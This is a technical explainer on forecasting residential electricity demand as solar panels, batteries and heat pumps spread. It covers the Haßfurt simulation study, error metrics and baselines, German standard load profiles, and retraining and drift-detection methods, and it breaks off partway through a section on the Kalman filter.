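*Electricity Demand Forecasting in Future Grid States*, by Daniel Bayer and colleagues (2024), uses a simulation of the town of Haßfurt to compare today's grid with two possible grids of 2037. The simulation starts from hourly smart-meter records from 2019 to 2021 for 3,511 households, counting a multi-storey building as one, which cover almost all the town's residential buildings. It then adds solar panels and batteries to randomly chosen buildings in a digital twin, a computer model in which each building has its own recorded demand. It uses roof maps to work out how much solar each building can hold, and copies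 the new panels' output from systems already metered in the town.

In 2021, Haßfurt had 9.0 MW of rooftop solar and 0.4 MW of home battery power. The target scenario gives the town a share of Germany's national targets for 2037 in proportion to its number of residential buildings, which comes to 32 MW of solar and 15.2 MW of battery power. The trend scenario extends past growth in a straight line and adds 19 MW of solar and 8.8 MW of battery power.

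| Residential buildings | Current grid | Target scenario | Trend scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without solar | 3,017 | 189 | 1,328 |
| With solar only | 377 | 1,179 | 888 |
| With solar and battery | 117 | 2,143 | 1,295 |

The forecasts cover total residential demand in each hour of the next day, excluding the power that homes feed into the grid. If one home exports 2 kW while its neighbour draws 1 kW, the total is 1 kW, although net load is −1 kW. In the scenarios, the town's homes together exported power in 26% to 31% of hours. A grid operator also has to plan for those exports, but the study did not test forecasts of them.

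Bayer and colleagues trained two neural networks, an LSTM and a CNN-LSTM, on the first 664 days and tested them on the remaining 365. The CNN-LSTM adds convolutional layers, which pick out short patterns in a series. They also tested using the previous day's load or the load a week earlier as the forecast, and ARIMA, a statistical model that extrapolates from recent values and errors, fitted each time to the past five days. The standard load profile appears only for the current grid because none exists for 2037. RMSE is in kilowatts.

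| Method | Current: RMSE | Current: MAPE | Target: RMSE | Target: MAPE | Trend: RMSE | Trend: MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 190.4 | 6.7% | 352.8 | 26.2% | 259.3 | 11.6% |
| CNN-LSTM | 182.4 | 6.2% | 359.2 | 27.0% | 255.5 | 12.1% |
| Previous day | 186.8 | 6.4% | 374.3 | 23.2% | 276.0 | 10.6% |
| Week earlier | 194.2 | 6.2% | 474.8 | 31.0% | 341.4 | 13.5% |
| ARIMA | 246.7 | 8.0% | 435.0 | 30.1% | 297.0 | 11.8% |
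| Standard load profile | 579.9 | 25.0% | – | – | – | – |

The study trained a new LSTM on 664 days of each scenario and tested it on later days of the same scenario. The LSTM's RMSE was 85% higher in the target scenario than in the current grid, and 36% higher in the trend scenario. These increases reflect a harder forecasting task. The study did not test today's models on the future grids, so it did not measure how much accuracy they would lose as solar panels are added.

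The forecast that repeats the previous day's load supports this reading. It involves no training, so *f*<sub>P</sub> and *f*<sub>Q</sub> are the same forecast and its outdated-model loss is zero by definition. Its RMSE still doubled in the target scenario, even though median demand fell from 1,613 to 816 kW. The LSTM's error rose from 12% of median demand to 43%.

Bayer and colleagues suspect that cloudy summer days are the main cause, because the models predict them poorly and the resulting errors are larger when there are more panels. Their networks used only past demand as input, so the 85% applies to forecasters without a weather forecast. It is probably too pessimistic for most grid operators, because a weather forecast might lower the error in the scenarios considerably. The figure may be too optimistic in another respect, because the simulation left out additional heat pumps and electric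 cars.

### The gain over simple forecasts

The paper's abstract reports that LSTM approaches cut RMSE by up to 68.5%, "especially in future grid states". The 68.5% comes from the current grid, where the CNN-LSTM had an RMSE of 182.4 kW and the standard load profile had one of 579.9 kW, and no such comparison exists for the future grids.

The standard load profile is also a very weak baseline. Repeating yesterday's load gives a 68% lower error. Compared with yesterday's load, the better network in each case lowers RMSE by 2.4% in the current grid, 5.7% in the target scenario and 7.4% in the trend scenario. The plain LSTM does slightly worse than yesterday's load in the current grid. So the networks do seem to become more useful as solar spreads, as the abstract suggests, but their advantage is a few percent.

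Bayer and colleagues report that the advantage in the trend scenario is statistically significant, with *p* below 0.01. Their test has 8,736 degrees of freedom, about the number of hours in a year, so it appears to treat each hour as a separate observation. But errors in neighbouring hours tend to be correlated. For example, a forecaster who fails to predict a cloudy morning is likely to be wrong until the afternoon. The evidence is therefore closer to 365 independent days than 8,736 independent hours, so the true uncertainty is larger than the *p*-value implies.

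The ranking reverses under MAPE. Using yesterday's load as the forecast gives an error of 23.2% in the target scenario, against 26.2% for the LSTM, and 10.6% in the trend scenario, against 11.6%. Someone who looked only at MAPE would conclude that the networks are not worth using in a solar-heavy grid.

### Why MAPE fails near zero demand

Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the actual load, so a few sunny hours come to dominate the average as solar panels push midday demand towards zero. MAPE also favours low forecasts, because a forecast can be too high by any percentage, but a non-negative forecast can't be more than 100% too low. A forecast of zero for every hour would score exactly 100%.

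Suppose again that 95% of the 1,000 homes have solar, so that the noon load is 50 kW on clear days and 335 kW on cloudy ones. Suppose also that the weather is the same as the day before 60% of the time. A model that minimises squared error forecasts the average of the possible loads, weighted by their probabilities. After a clear day, that average is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 335 = 164 kW, and after a cloudy day it is 221 kW.

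| Forecast | RMSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 140 kW | 157% |
| Yesterday's load | 180 kW | 131% |
| Always 50 kW | 202 kW | 43% |

The two scores rank the forecasts in opposite orders. The forecast based on sun every day has the best MAPE of the three, although it is 285 kW too low on half of all days. On those days, the grid operator would have to find most of the town's power at the last minute.

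*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the best forecast depends on the error measure. The mean of the possible outcomes minimizes expected squared error, and their median minimizes expected absolute error. For absolute percentage error, the best forecast is the median of a distribution that gives each outcome *y* an extra weight of 1/*y*, which pulls the forecast towards small values. If outcomes close to zero are common enough, no best forecast exists, and moving any forecast closer to zero improves its expected score.

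Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price and three people who forecast it. One knew the process that generated the price and forecast its true mean each day, one always forecast 5, and one always forecast 0.05. The person who always forecast 0.05 had the lowest average absolute percentage error, about 18 times lower than that of the person who knew the process. In the three most recent surveys of businesses that Gneiting cites, between 44% and 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error.

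The Haßfurt networks were trained on squared error, so they learned to predict the mean, which MAPE penalizes. This probably explains at least part of the reversal. Bayer and colleagues advise against using MAPE to compare models in future grids and recommend measures such as RMSE. The same advice applies to measuring how much harder the forecasting task has become. The LSTM's MAPE almost quadrupled in the target scenario, from 6.7% to 26.2%, but much of that increase comes from dividing by smaller loads.

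### Training and testing in both regimes

Measuring both terms requires three tests. The table lists them with their RMSE in kilowatts for the constant forecast in the 1,000-home example and for the Haßfurt LSTM in the target scenario.

| Training data | Test data | Error | Example | Haßfurt LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old regime | Old regime | *R*<sub>P</sub>(*f*<sub>P</sub>) | 21 | 190.4 |
| Old regime | New regime | *R*<sub>Q</sub>(*f*<sub>P</sub>) | 703.1 | not measured |
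| New regime | New regime | *R*<sub>Q</sub>(*f*<sub>Q</sub>) | 142.5 | 352.8 |

The difference between the lower two rows is outdated-model loss, and the difference between the bottom and top rows is difficulty change. A fair comparison requires both models to use the same method and the same amount of training data, and neither can be trained on the test days.

Filling the gap for Haßfurt would mean running the network trained on the current grid on the test year of each scenario. This would take little work, since the simulation already provides the data and training the LSTM took 73 seconds on a laptop processor. The result is hard to guess. Like any model that receives recent load, the network would start from roughly the right level, but it would probably underestimate how much a cloudy day changes the load.

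A simulation also keeps the weather and people's habits the same in both regimes. With real data, the old and new regimes fall in different years, and a hard winter in the later one would show up as difficulty change even if nobody had installed new equipment.

The test that trains on new data is the hardest to carry out in practice. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying distribution shift in machine learning, recommends this test but could not train on new data alone for any of the datasets, because there was never enough of it. For several datasets, it used a mixture of old and new data instead. One of these datasets tests how well models find heads of wheat in photographs. A model trained on the original regions scored 49.6% in new ones, while a model trained on the mixture scored 63.3% on the same task. Heads of wheat are harder to tell apart where they grow densely,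 so comparing scores between regions would have mixed up the effect of crowded fields with the effect of an unsuitable model.

Retraining does not always close such a gap. *WILDS* also uses records of New York police stops to predict whether a stopped pedestrian had a weapon. Accuracy differed widely between racial groups and between locations. Training models specifically on the groups or places with the worst results did not reduce the differences. *WILDS* concludes that the data for these groups and places was probably noisier, possibly because of biased policing. In the decomposition, noisier data counts as a difference in difficulty.

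In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) ran the comparison on language models. They trained one model on text up to September 2017 and another on the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019, then tested both on unseen documents from those two years. They scored the models by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next word a higher probability. The older model's perplexity was 6% higher on one collection of news and 16% higher on a larger one. They compared the models month by month because some months have longer documents, which raise perplexity for any model. Only 6% of the newer model's training data in the first collection came from the test period, and 35% in the second, so the measured gaps may understate the full loss from using an outdated model.

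For a load forecaster, the London results suggest collecting about a year of data to train *f*<sub>Q</sub>, and then more to test it. Someone who can't wait that long can split the increase in error in another way, which needs no new model. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide it between covariate shift and a change in *P*(*y*|*x*). They train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and give most weight to the cases it can't place with confidence, since those occur in both regimes. Let *r*<sub>P</sub>(*x*) and *r*<sub>Q</sub>(*x*) be the old model's expected error at input *x* in each regime, and *S* the distribution of these shared inputs. Then

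$$R_Q(f_P) - R_P(f_P) = \underbrace{E_S[r_P] - E_P[r_P]}_{\text{inputs}} + \underbrace{E_S[r_Q - r_P]}_{\text{relation}} + \underbrace{E_Q[r_Q] - E_S[r_Q]}_{\text{inputs}}$$

The left-hand input term grows when familiar but difficult cases, such as ordinary cold evenings, become more common in the new regime. The right-hand input term grows when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in its training data, such as nights at −10 °C. The relation term compares errors at the same inputs, so it would capture the effect of a household's new electric car. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses a simpler split into inputs and relation, then searches for subgroups with a large loss of accuracy. A forecaster could use this to check whether the errors come mainly from streets with many solar panels.

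The forecaster can't tell from this split whether retraining will help. The relation term grows when a household starts charging a car at eleven every night, which a new model would soon learn. It also grows when the household charges at random times, but a new model with the same inputs would still miss most of that charging.

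## Baselines matched to the regime

Training a second model on the new regime can take a year of data, but a forecaster can compare an existing model with a simple baseline at once. The usual measure is the **skill score**:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{error of model}}{\text{error of baseline}}$$

The model's error and the baseline's error must come from the same period. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) explains that a skill score of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and a negative score means the baseline was better. The 68.5% gain in the Haßfurt study was a skill score of 0.685 against a weak baseline.

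### Outdated baselines

In the earlier example of 1,000 homes at noon, when 95% have solar, the model that forecasts a weighted average of the possible loads predicts 164 kW after a clear day and 221 kW after a cloudy one. Its RMSE is 139.6 kW, and its skill score depends heavily on the baseline.

| Baseline | RMSE of baseline | Skill score of model |
|---|---|---|
| Average load when 14% of homes had solar (881 kW) | 703.1 kW | 0.80 |
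| Yesterday's load | 180.2 kW | 0.23 |
| Average load now (192.5 kW) | 142.5 kW | 0.02 |

A developer could truthfully report that this model removes 80% of the baseline's error. But almost all of that gain comes from accounting for the solar panels that most homes now have, and the average in the last row accounts for them too.

Meteorologists faced this problem long ago. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, notes general agreement that the most accurate naive forecast should be the reference. A weighted combination of persistence and the long-run average is more accurate than either alone, but Murphy found that this result had hardly affected how people scored forecasts. In the example, the best combination gives yesterday's load a weight of 0.2 and the current average a weight of 0.8. After a clear day with a load of 50 kW,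 the combined forecast is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 192.5 = 164 kW. The model's forecast is the same, so the model has no skill relative to the best naive baseline.

Pooling results from different regimes can also inflate the score. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) warn that skill scores can mislead when the samples come from places or dates with different long-run averages. Suppose half the test days come from when 14% of homes had solar and half from when 95% did, and the baseline is the average over all of them, 537 kW. A forecaster who issues 881 kW on every early day and 192.5 kW on every late day scores 0.72, even though these forecasts don't distinguish clear days from cloudy ones. The same forecasts score zero when each regime is scored separately against its own average.

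### The effect on real loads

ChandraMohan (2026), in *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models*, kept the forecasts fixed and changed only the baseline. The forecasts came from two pre-trained models, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, and covered eight hourly load series in up to four quarters of a year. One baseline repeated the load of a week earlier. The other was whichever of four simple rules had the lowest error over an earlier period of 42 days:

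- repeat the last day;
- repeat the last week;
- use last week's values for Saturdays, Sundays and Mondays and the last day's values otherwise;
- blend the last day and the last week, with a weight tuned on the same 42 days.

The table gives the median skill scores, based on mean absolute error.

| Forecast horizon | Model | Against last week's load | Against the selected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
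| 1 day | Chronos-Bolt | 0.361 | 0.184 |
| 1 day | Chronos-2 | 0.390 | 0.234 |
| 1 week | Chronos-Bolt | 0.173 | 0.119 |
| 1 week | Chronos-2 | 0.187 | 0.153 |

For day-ahead forecasts, the better baseline halved Chronos-Bolt's median skill score but barely reduced the number of cases in which the model clearly won, from 23 of 30 to 22. For week-ahead forecasts, the clear wins fell from 21 to 14. The effect was especially large in one zone of the Moroccan city of Tetouan, where Chronos-Bolt's error was 543.8, compared with 921.0 for last week's load and 607.4 for the selected rule. Its skill score there was 0.41 against last week's load and 0.105 against the selected rule.

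The selected rule can also be the weaker baseline, because a rule that worked best over six weeks may not work best over the next six. In another zone of Tetouan, its error was 865.8, compared with 814.0 for last week's load, and the same thing happened in 5 of the 30 week-ahead cases. On one Portuguese meter, 99.4% of the hourly values in 2014 exactly equalled those of a week earlier. Persistence was almost perfect there, so even a model with a small error could have a very negative skill score.

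### How standard load profiles work

A persistence forecast requires recent readings, which many customers' meters don't supply. Stromnetz Berlin's *Standardlastprofile ab 01.01.2025* exempts low-voltage customers who use less than 100,000 kWh a year from quarter-hourly metering. The operator uses standard load profiles for them instead.

Gabrielski and Häger (2025), in *Advancing Standard Load Profiles with Data-Driven Techniques and Recent Datasets*, describe how the German method builds a profile from a sample of metered customers:

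1. Scale each customer's readings to a consumption of 1,000 kWh a year, then combine them.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the daily totals over the year. This is the seasonal adjustment function. Divide each day's readings by its value, so that the seasons don't count twice.
3. Sort the days into winter, summer and a transition season, and within each season into workdays, Saturdays and Sundays.
4. Average the readings for each quarter-hour in each of the nine groups.

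The result is nine typical days of 96 values each. standardlastprofile's *Generate a standard load profile*, the guide to a software package for these profiles, shows how to apply them. For a household that uses *A* kWh a year, the forecast for time *t* on day *d* of the year is

$$\hat{y}_t = \frac{A}{1000} \cdot F(d) \cdot p(t)$$

where *p*(*t*) is the value for that season, day type and quarter-hour, and the seasonal adjustment function is

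$$F(d) = -3.92 \times 10^{-10} d^4 + 3.20 \times 10^{-7} d^3 - 7.02 \times 10^{-5} d^2 + 2.10 \times 10^{-3} d + 1.24$$

The 1999 household profile gives 70.8 watts for the first quarter-hour after midnight on a winter Saturday. On 10 January *F* is 1.254, so the forecast for a household that uses 3,500 kWh a year is 3.5 × 1.254 × 70.8 ≈ 311 watts. By 1 July *F* has fallen to 0.80. The profiles for shops and farms don't use *F*, because shops and farms vary less in consumption over the year.

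Public holidays count as Sundays, and Christmas Eve and New Year's Eve count as Saturdays unless they fall on a Sunday. Gabrielski and Häger checked these rules by training a classifier to recognise day types from the shape of the load. It classified most public holidays as Sundays and Christmas Eve as a Saturday, but New Year's Eve as a Sunday. They also found that consumption rises on Friday afternoons, which a single curve for all workdays can't reproduce.

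### The German revision of 2025

The German electricity industry's association published its first standard load profiles in 1999, based on 1,209 metered series. Its successor, BDEW, replaced them in March 2025. According to BDEW's *Hinweise zu den aktualisierten Standardlastprofilen Strom* (2025), the old profiles had become less and less suitable because of longer-term changes such as new shop opening hours, households that generate their own power and appliances that can shift their consumption. The new profiles have separate curves for each month rather than for each of three seasons, and three of the profiles are now for households.

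| Profile | Household | Years of data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H25 | No known solar panels | 2018–2019 | Totals from 62 network operators |
| P25 | Solar panels | 2022–2023 | 400 metered series |
| S25 | Solar panels and battery | 2022–2023 | 200 metered series |

If the network operator knows that a home has solar panels, it assigns P25 instead of H25, and if it knows of a battery as well, it assigns S25. A home whose equipment the operator doesn't know about stays on H25. P25 and S25 describe only the power that homes draw from the grid. Operators account separately for the power that homes feed into the grid.

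BDEW warns that the P25 profile assumes average sunshine for the month, but a bright day can have five times as much solar radiation as a dark day in the same month. BDEW also expects P25 to become less accurate as people install more solar. One likely reason is that newer systems will differ in size from those on the 400 metered homes.

S25 may be even less reliable, because its sample has only 200 series. When Gabrielski and Häger built profiles from random subsets of their data, the error fell quickly up to about 330 series, and they suggest using at least 300. Their test also used homes without solar panels, and homes with batteries of different sizes probably need a larger sample.

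The H25 profile includes a little of the effect of solar panels, because some homes already had them in 2018 and 2019. Therefore, an operator who moves every solar home to P25 and keeps H25 for the rest counts some solar output twice.

Over a whole year, H25 follows the 1999 household profile closely, according to a comparison by standardlastprofile. P25 and S25 depart from it in spring and summer, when solar homes draw less from the grid. But the comparison adds up energy over the year, which hides changes within the day. Gabrielski and Häger examined data from more than 1,000 newer smart meters, excluding homes with solar panels or electric cars, and found lower morning and midday peaks and a smaller difference between day and night than in the 1999 profile. These customers had chosen to pay for a smart meter, and many of the readings date from around the pandemic, so the typical household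 may have changed less.

Operators may adopt the new profiles, keep the 1999 ones, use their own or combine several, but BDEW urges them to test the effect on their network before switching. Berlin's list from January 2025, two months before the revision, already combined a household profile made for the city with the 1999 profiles for businesses and farms.

### Mixture baselines

Separate profiles let a forecaster construct a regime-aware baseline, a simple reference forecast for the regime in which the model is judged, before anyone has metered that regime. The forecaster adds up the profiles, weighted by the number of homes of each type:

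$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_k n_k \cdot \frac{A_k}{1000} \cdot p_k(t)$$

Here *n*<sub>k</sub> is the expected number of homes of type *k*, *A*<sub>k</sub> is the energy such a home draws from the grid in a year, and *p*<sub>k</sub>(*t*) is its profile after seasonal adjustment. *A*<sub>k</sub> has to be current too. A home draws less from the grid once it has solar panels, so the previous year's meter reading would make the forecast too high.

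In the 1,000-home example, a home without solar draws 1 kW at noon and one with solar draws 0.15 kW on average. If the forecaster expects 95% of homes to have solar, the mixture is 50 × 1 + 950 × 0.15 = 192.5 kW. This equals the current average in the first table, and calculating it required no load data from the new regime.

Errors in the register of installations make the mixture less accurate. The table shows the effect when 95% of homes have solar but the register lists fewer.

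| Homes with solar in the register | Mixture forecast | RMSE | Skill score of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 192.5 kW | 142.5 kW | 0.02 |
| 90% | 235 kW | 148.7 kW | 0.06 |
| 80% | 320 kW | 191.2 kW | 0.27 |
| 14% | 881 kW | 703.1 kW | 0.80 |

Each home missing from the register adds 0.85 kW to the forecast. Once about 130 homes are missing, yesterday's load is the better baseline. A register can fall that far behind in a year. If installations grow by 17% a year, as small British solar capacity recently did, a year-old register is missing 138 of the 950 systems.

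Batteries missing from the register cause errors at other hours. Suppose a home with solar panels draws 1 kW at eight in the evening, and one that also has a battery draws 0.3 kW. If the register lists the panels but omits 150 batteries, the mixture is 105 kW too high at that hour but may still be nearly right at noon.

A forecaster can adapt profiles to changed habits in the same way, for example by using the Saturday profile for every day of a lockdown.

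### Heat pump profiles

BDEW's 2025 revision has no profile for heat pumps, whose load depends on temperature far more than on the calendar. German operators use a family of curves instead. Westfalen Weser Netz's *Regelungen zur Anwendung von Lastprofilen* provides one daily curve for each degree Celsius and selects it by an equivalent temperature,

$$T_{eq} = 0.5\,T_d + 0.3\,T_{d-1} + 0.15\,T_{d-2} + 0.05\,T_{d-3}$$

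where *T*<sub>d</sub> is the mean temperature of day *d*. If the temperature drops from 0 to −10 °C and stays there, the equivalent temperature is −5 °C on the first cold day, −8 °C on the second and −9.5 °C on the third. The delay makes sense because buildings cool slowly. Netze Duisburg's *Temperaturabhängige Lastprofile (TLP)* sets out the same kind of profile, which the network operators' association developed with the university in Cottbus.

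The method has gaps. Westfalen Weser Netz can't separate a heat pump's load from the rest of the home's when both share an ordinary single-tariff meter. Stromnetz Berlin uses its coldest curve, for −15 °C, on all colder days as well, although heat demand keeps rising as temperatures fall.

Munich's municipal utility found that its heat pump profile needed revision and commissioned *Wärmepumpenstudie* (Krause, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2026) to compare it with operating data from thousands of heat pumps. The profile is nearly flat, with a dip in the afternoon. The real pumps draw much less at night, and their morning peak is about 50% above the day's average. A forecasting model could beat the old profile just by learning that people heat less at night.

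Even the new profiles are based on little data from very cold days. One of the datasets contains 13,575 daily records between 5 and 10 °C but only 14 below −10 °C, so Krause and colleagues used simulations for the coldest curves. They also expect the curves to change as more customers choose tariffs that follow the market price, because many pumps would then run in the same cheap hours.

### Choosing a baseline

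| Baseline | Information needed | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's load | Yesterday's meter readings | The weather or type of day changes |
| Last week's load | Readings from a week ago | The weather differs, or the regime changed within the week |
| Standard load profile | Customer type and annual consumption | Customers no longer resemble the metered sample |
| Mixture of profiles | A profile and an up-to-date count for each type of home | The register is out of date, or the weather is unusual |
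| Last year's model | Old training data and current inputs | The relation between inputs and load has changed |

Persistence has the advantage of updating itself, and profiles can too if customers have suitable meters. In *Adaptively coping with concept drifts in energy time series forecasting using profiles*, Heidrich, Ludwig and colleagues (2022) combined several kinds of profile with a linear regression and tested them on university buildings. They added a lasting 2 kW step to one consumer's load. With a fixed profile, the error was 2.09 times that of using last week's load as the forecast (a skill score of −1.09). With a profile that gave each new day a weight of 30% and the existing profile 70%, the error was 0.61 times that of last week's load (a skill score of 0.39).

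After five workdays, only 0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 17% of that workday profile dates from before the change. The drawback of adapting this fast is that a single odd day also gets a weight of 30%. The step was also an easy case because it raised the load by the same amount at every hour, whereas solar panels change the shape of the daily load, and the change differs from day to day.

Last year's model is a useful baseline for deciding whether to retrain. The new model's skill score against it is the outdated-model loss as a share of the old model's error. But the old model may have become so inaccurate that almost any replacement looks good, and in American cities in 2020 some models did worse than persistence. To judge whether the new model is good, forecasters should also compare it with the best simple baseline available. Choosing that baseline after seeing the test results makes it look slightly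 too strong, so ChandraMohan's method of selecting it on earlier data is fairer. The earlier data has to come from the same regime, or the selection may favour a baseline that is already out of date.

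## Retraining and continuous updating

A forecaster whose model has become outdated can retrain it on a schedule, retrain it when a statistical test detects a change, or adjust it slightly after every observation. All three rely on the meter readings that arrive after each forecast. They differ in how soon those readings change the model and how much a few odd readings can distort it.

### Scheduled retraining

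Retraining a model means fitting it again from scratch, for example every night or every month. Full-history retraining uses all the data collected so far. Sliding-window retraining uses only the most recent data, such as the last 56 days, and drops the oldest day whenever a new one arrives.

Suppose a town's noon load averages 100 MW for two years, then falls to 80 MW and stays there. Two months later, a model that forecasts the average of its full history predicts (24 × 100 + 2 × 80)/26 ≈ 98.5 MW, while one with a two-month window predicts 80 MW. But a short window leaves out most of the year, which made the London network trained only on August and September less accurate. Frequent retraining makes a short window safer, because the model only has to forecast the days just after its training data.

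Derzsi, Stinner and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Machine Learning Models for Complex Building Energy Load Predictions*, tested periodic retraining on the electricity use of a German daycare centre and the heat load of a district heating network in Munich. They trained a random forest on one year of data and forecast one hour ahead throughout the next, retraining every 1 to 28 days on windows of 7 to 182 days. Every combination of retraining interval and window length had a lower average error than no retraining. Daily retraining was best in both cases, with a window of 56 days for the daycare centre and 28 days for the heating network. They chose these settings using the same year of data they scored them on, so a forecaster who had to choose in advance would probably do slightly worse.

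Daily retraining isn't always worth the work. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) reports that models that learn from many series at once often stayed as accurate when retrained less frequently. This is probably because changes in any one series affect them less. The paper cites savings in computing cost of up to 75%. Retraining only on recent data can also save energy. For models that predict computer failures, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues found that scheduled retraining on a sliding window used almost 25% less energy than retraining on the full history, with little effect on accuracy.

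### How a drift detector works

A drift detector is a statistical test that runs alongside the model and triggers retraining when something has changed. One of the oldest, the Drift Detection Method (DDM), counts mistakes. A load forecast is never simply right or wrong, so the forecaster first has to decide how large an error counts as a mistake. Derzsi, Stinner and colleagues (2025), in *Performance-based drift detection for active machine learning model adaption*, set the limit at the mean absolute error on the training data plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of those errors. The method then works as follows:

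1. After each forecast, compute the share of mistakes so far, *e*, and its standard deviation, σ = √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of forecasts.
2. Remember the lowest values reached, *e*<sub>min</sub> and σ<sub>min</sub>.
3. Issue a warning when *e* + σ reaches *e*<sub>min</sub> + 2σ<sub>min</sub>, and signal drift when it reaches *e*<sub>min</sub> + 3σ<sub>min</sub>.
4. Retrain on the data since the warning, adding some earlier days if there are too few, and start counting again.

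Suppose a model has made 10 mistakes in 100 days, its best record so far, so that *e*<sub>min</sub> = 0.10 and σ<sub>min</sub> = 0.03. The warning level is 0.16 and the drift level is 0.19. A new regime begins on day 101, and every forecast from then on is a mistake. After four days *e* + σ is 0.168, which triggers the warning, and after seven days it is 0.194, which triggers retraining. If only every other forecast is a mistake, detection takes more than two weeks.

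DDM also reacts more slowly after a long stable period. With 100 mistakes in 1,000 days, the drift level is lower, at about 0.128, but each new mistake hardly changes the average, so detection takes 21 bad days instead of seven. Adaptive Windowing (ADWIN) avoids this by comparing recent errors with older ones. It tries splitting its record of errors at every possible point, and signals drift if the averages on the two sides differ by more than chance would plausibly explain. It then discards the older part, and the forecaster retrains on the remaining period.

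The 2024 study compared both detectors with daily retraining. The table gives the mean absolute error and the number of models trained over the year.

| Method | Daycare: models | Daycare: error | Heating network: models | Heating network: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 1 | 0.479 kW | 1 | 124 kW |
| Retrain daily | 365 | 0.355 kW | 365 | 72 kW |
| ADWIN | 27 | 0.436 kW | 34 | 90 kW |
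| DDM | 10 | 0.503 kW | 16 | 97 kW |

In Derzsi and colleagues' table, daily retraining removed 26% of the fixed model's error at the daycare centre and 42% in the heating network. The ADWIN detector removed 9% and 27%, and the DDM detector made the daycare forecasts slightly worse. These results don't really support the paper's conclusion that the detectors performed similarly to daily retraining at a lower cost.

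### Fast reaction and stability

The daycare centre closed on 16 March 2020 because of the pandemic, and DDM signalled drift on 19 March. Reacting this quickly leaves very little data for the new model, and both detectors typically retrained on seven to ten days of data. In the heating network, ADWIN triggered retraining in early winter and the forecasts visibly improved, but another alarm followed within about a week, probably because the new model's first forecasts were poor. Waiting longer gives a better new model, but the old model's errors continue in the meantime.

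The amount of data needed for retraining varies a lot. Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain After Drift*, retrained several kinds of model on 128, 512 or 2,048 observations after each alarm. For a small neural network, 512 observations gave the best accuracy on data from a simulated chemical plant and the worst on recordings of human movement.

Their own method checks whether there is enough new data to retrain. After an alarm, it predicts each new observation from earlier ones, using a simple regression that can give more or less weight to the most similar cases. Retraining begins when giving similar cases more weight consistently reduces the errors and there are enough such cases, a sign that the new data contains a pattern a model can learn. The method generally did about as well as the best of the three fixed sizes, without tuning. Fujiwara and colleagues did not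 test it on electricity data. An hourly load series reaches 512 observations in about three weeks, which covers the weekly cycle but not the seasons, so a test based on predicting the next observation might trigger retraining too early.

### Triggered or scheduled retraining

*Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) also reports mixed results, using 16 series of processor and memory use from servers of the Dutch bank ING. Retraining when a detector signalled a change, instead of every month, cut the number of retrainings by 50% to 67%. Forecasts improved on seven series, got worse on eight and stayed the same on one. They worsened most, by 19%, on a server whose load changed suddenly and briefly. After each alarm the detector had to collect new reference data before it could signal again, and it missed changes in the meantime.

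Retraining can also make forecasts worse. In their 2025 study, Derzsi and colleagues forecast temperatures and valve positions for 35 heating and ventilation devices in 14 buildings, combining four detectors with three kinds of model. Every combination improved the average forecast for heat exchangers, by 9% to 36%, but ten of the twelve made it worse for boilers. The original boiler models had learned from a full year of data and were already accurate, while the new ones could start from as little as 28 days of data.

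A detector may also miss drift entirely. In *AdaptLSTM*, Miao, Yang and Cai (2026) forecast cloud server workloads and added artificial changes to the data. ADWIN and DDM never signalled drift, even when a sudden change roughly quadrupled the model's average error. Both had worked on the German buildings, so the failure probably depends on how the user scales the errors and sets the thresholds. A simpler rule, which compared the last 20 errors with the average on held-out data, triggered 42 small updates in 301 steps. On one dataset with a sudden change, its error was less than 1% lower than with 37 evenly spaced updates, but on another it was about a third lower.

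Even the best retraining policy may improve electricity forecasts only slightly. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Kwak, Jung and Park, 2027) tested a policy that retrains a forecasting model when a small network predicts, from recent errors, that the model is about to get worse. It compared this policy with five others on eight datasets. On the dataset of 321 hourly electricity-use series, the best policy lowered the mean squared error by 0.3%, 2% or 7%, depending on the forecasting model.

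The study also tested whether good timing matters by spacing the same number of retrainings evenly. With the simplest forecasting model, even spacing was worse than never retraining on four of the eight datasets. This looks like strong evidence that timing matters, but something else may explain part of the difference. On one dataset, the study's ordinary schedule of 16 retrainings had an error of 0.451, while about 17 evenly spaced ones had an error of 0.562, and two such similar schedules should give similar errors.

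Triggered retraining saves computing time mainly by retraining less often. Kwak and colleagues found that each retraining took about the same time whichever policy they used. Miao and colleagues say their method needs 20% as much computation as updating at every step, but the time spent on updates fell by only 45%, from 2.74 to 1.51 seconds.

In the failure-prediction study, the best detector for each dataset cut energy use by 44%, 8% and 6% compared with scheduled retraining. Two overly sensitive detectors used more energy than daily retraining. The amounts are trivial for models this small. On the dataset with the largest saving, a month of scheduled retraining used 191 kilojoules (about 0.05 kWh). Staff time probably matters more, since at ING a data scientist has to check each retrained model before it is used.

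### The Kalman filter

A Kalman filter adjusts a model slightly after every observation. De Vilmarest and colleagues apply one to a generalized additive model (GAM), a regression that adds up separate, possibly curved effects, such as one for temperature and one for the time of day. They fit the curves once and then keep their shapes fixed. After that, the filter updates only a coefficient on each curve, which makes its effect larger or smaller.

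Let *f*(*x*<sub>t</sub>) be the list of frozen effects for time *t* and θ<sub>t</sub> the list of coefficients. The method assumes that

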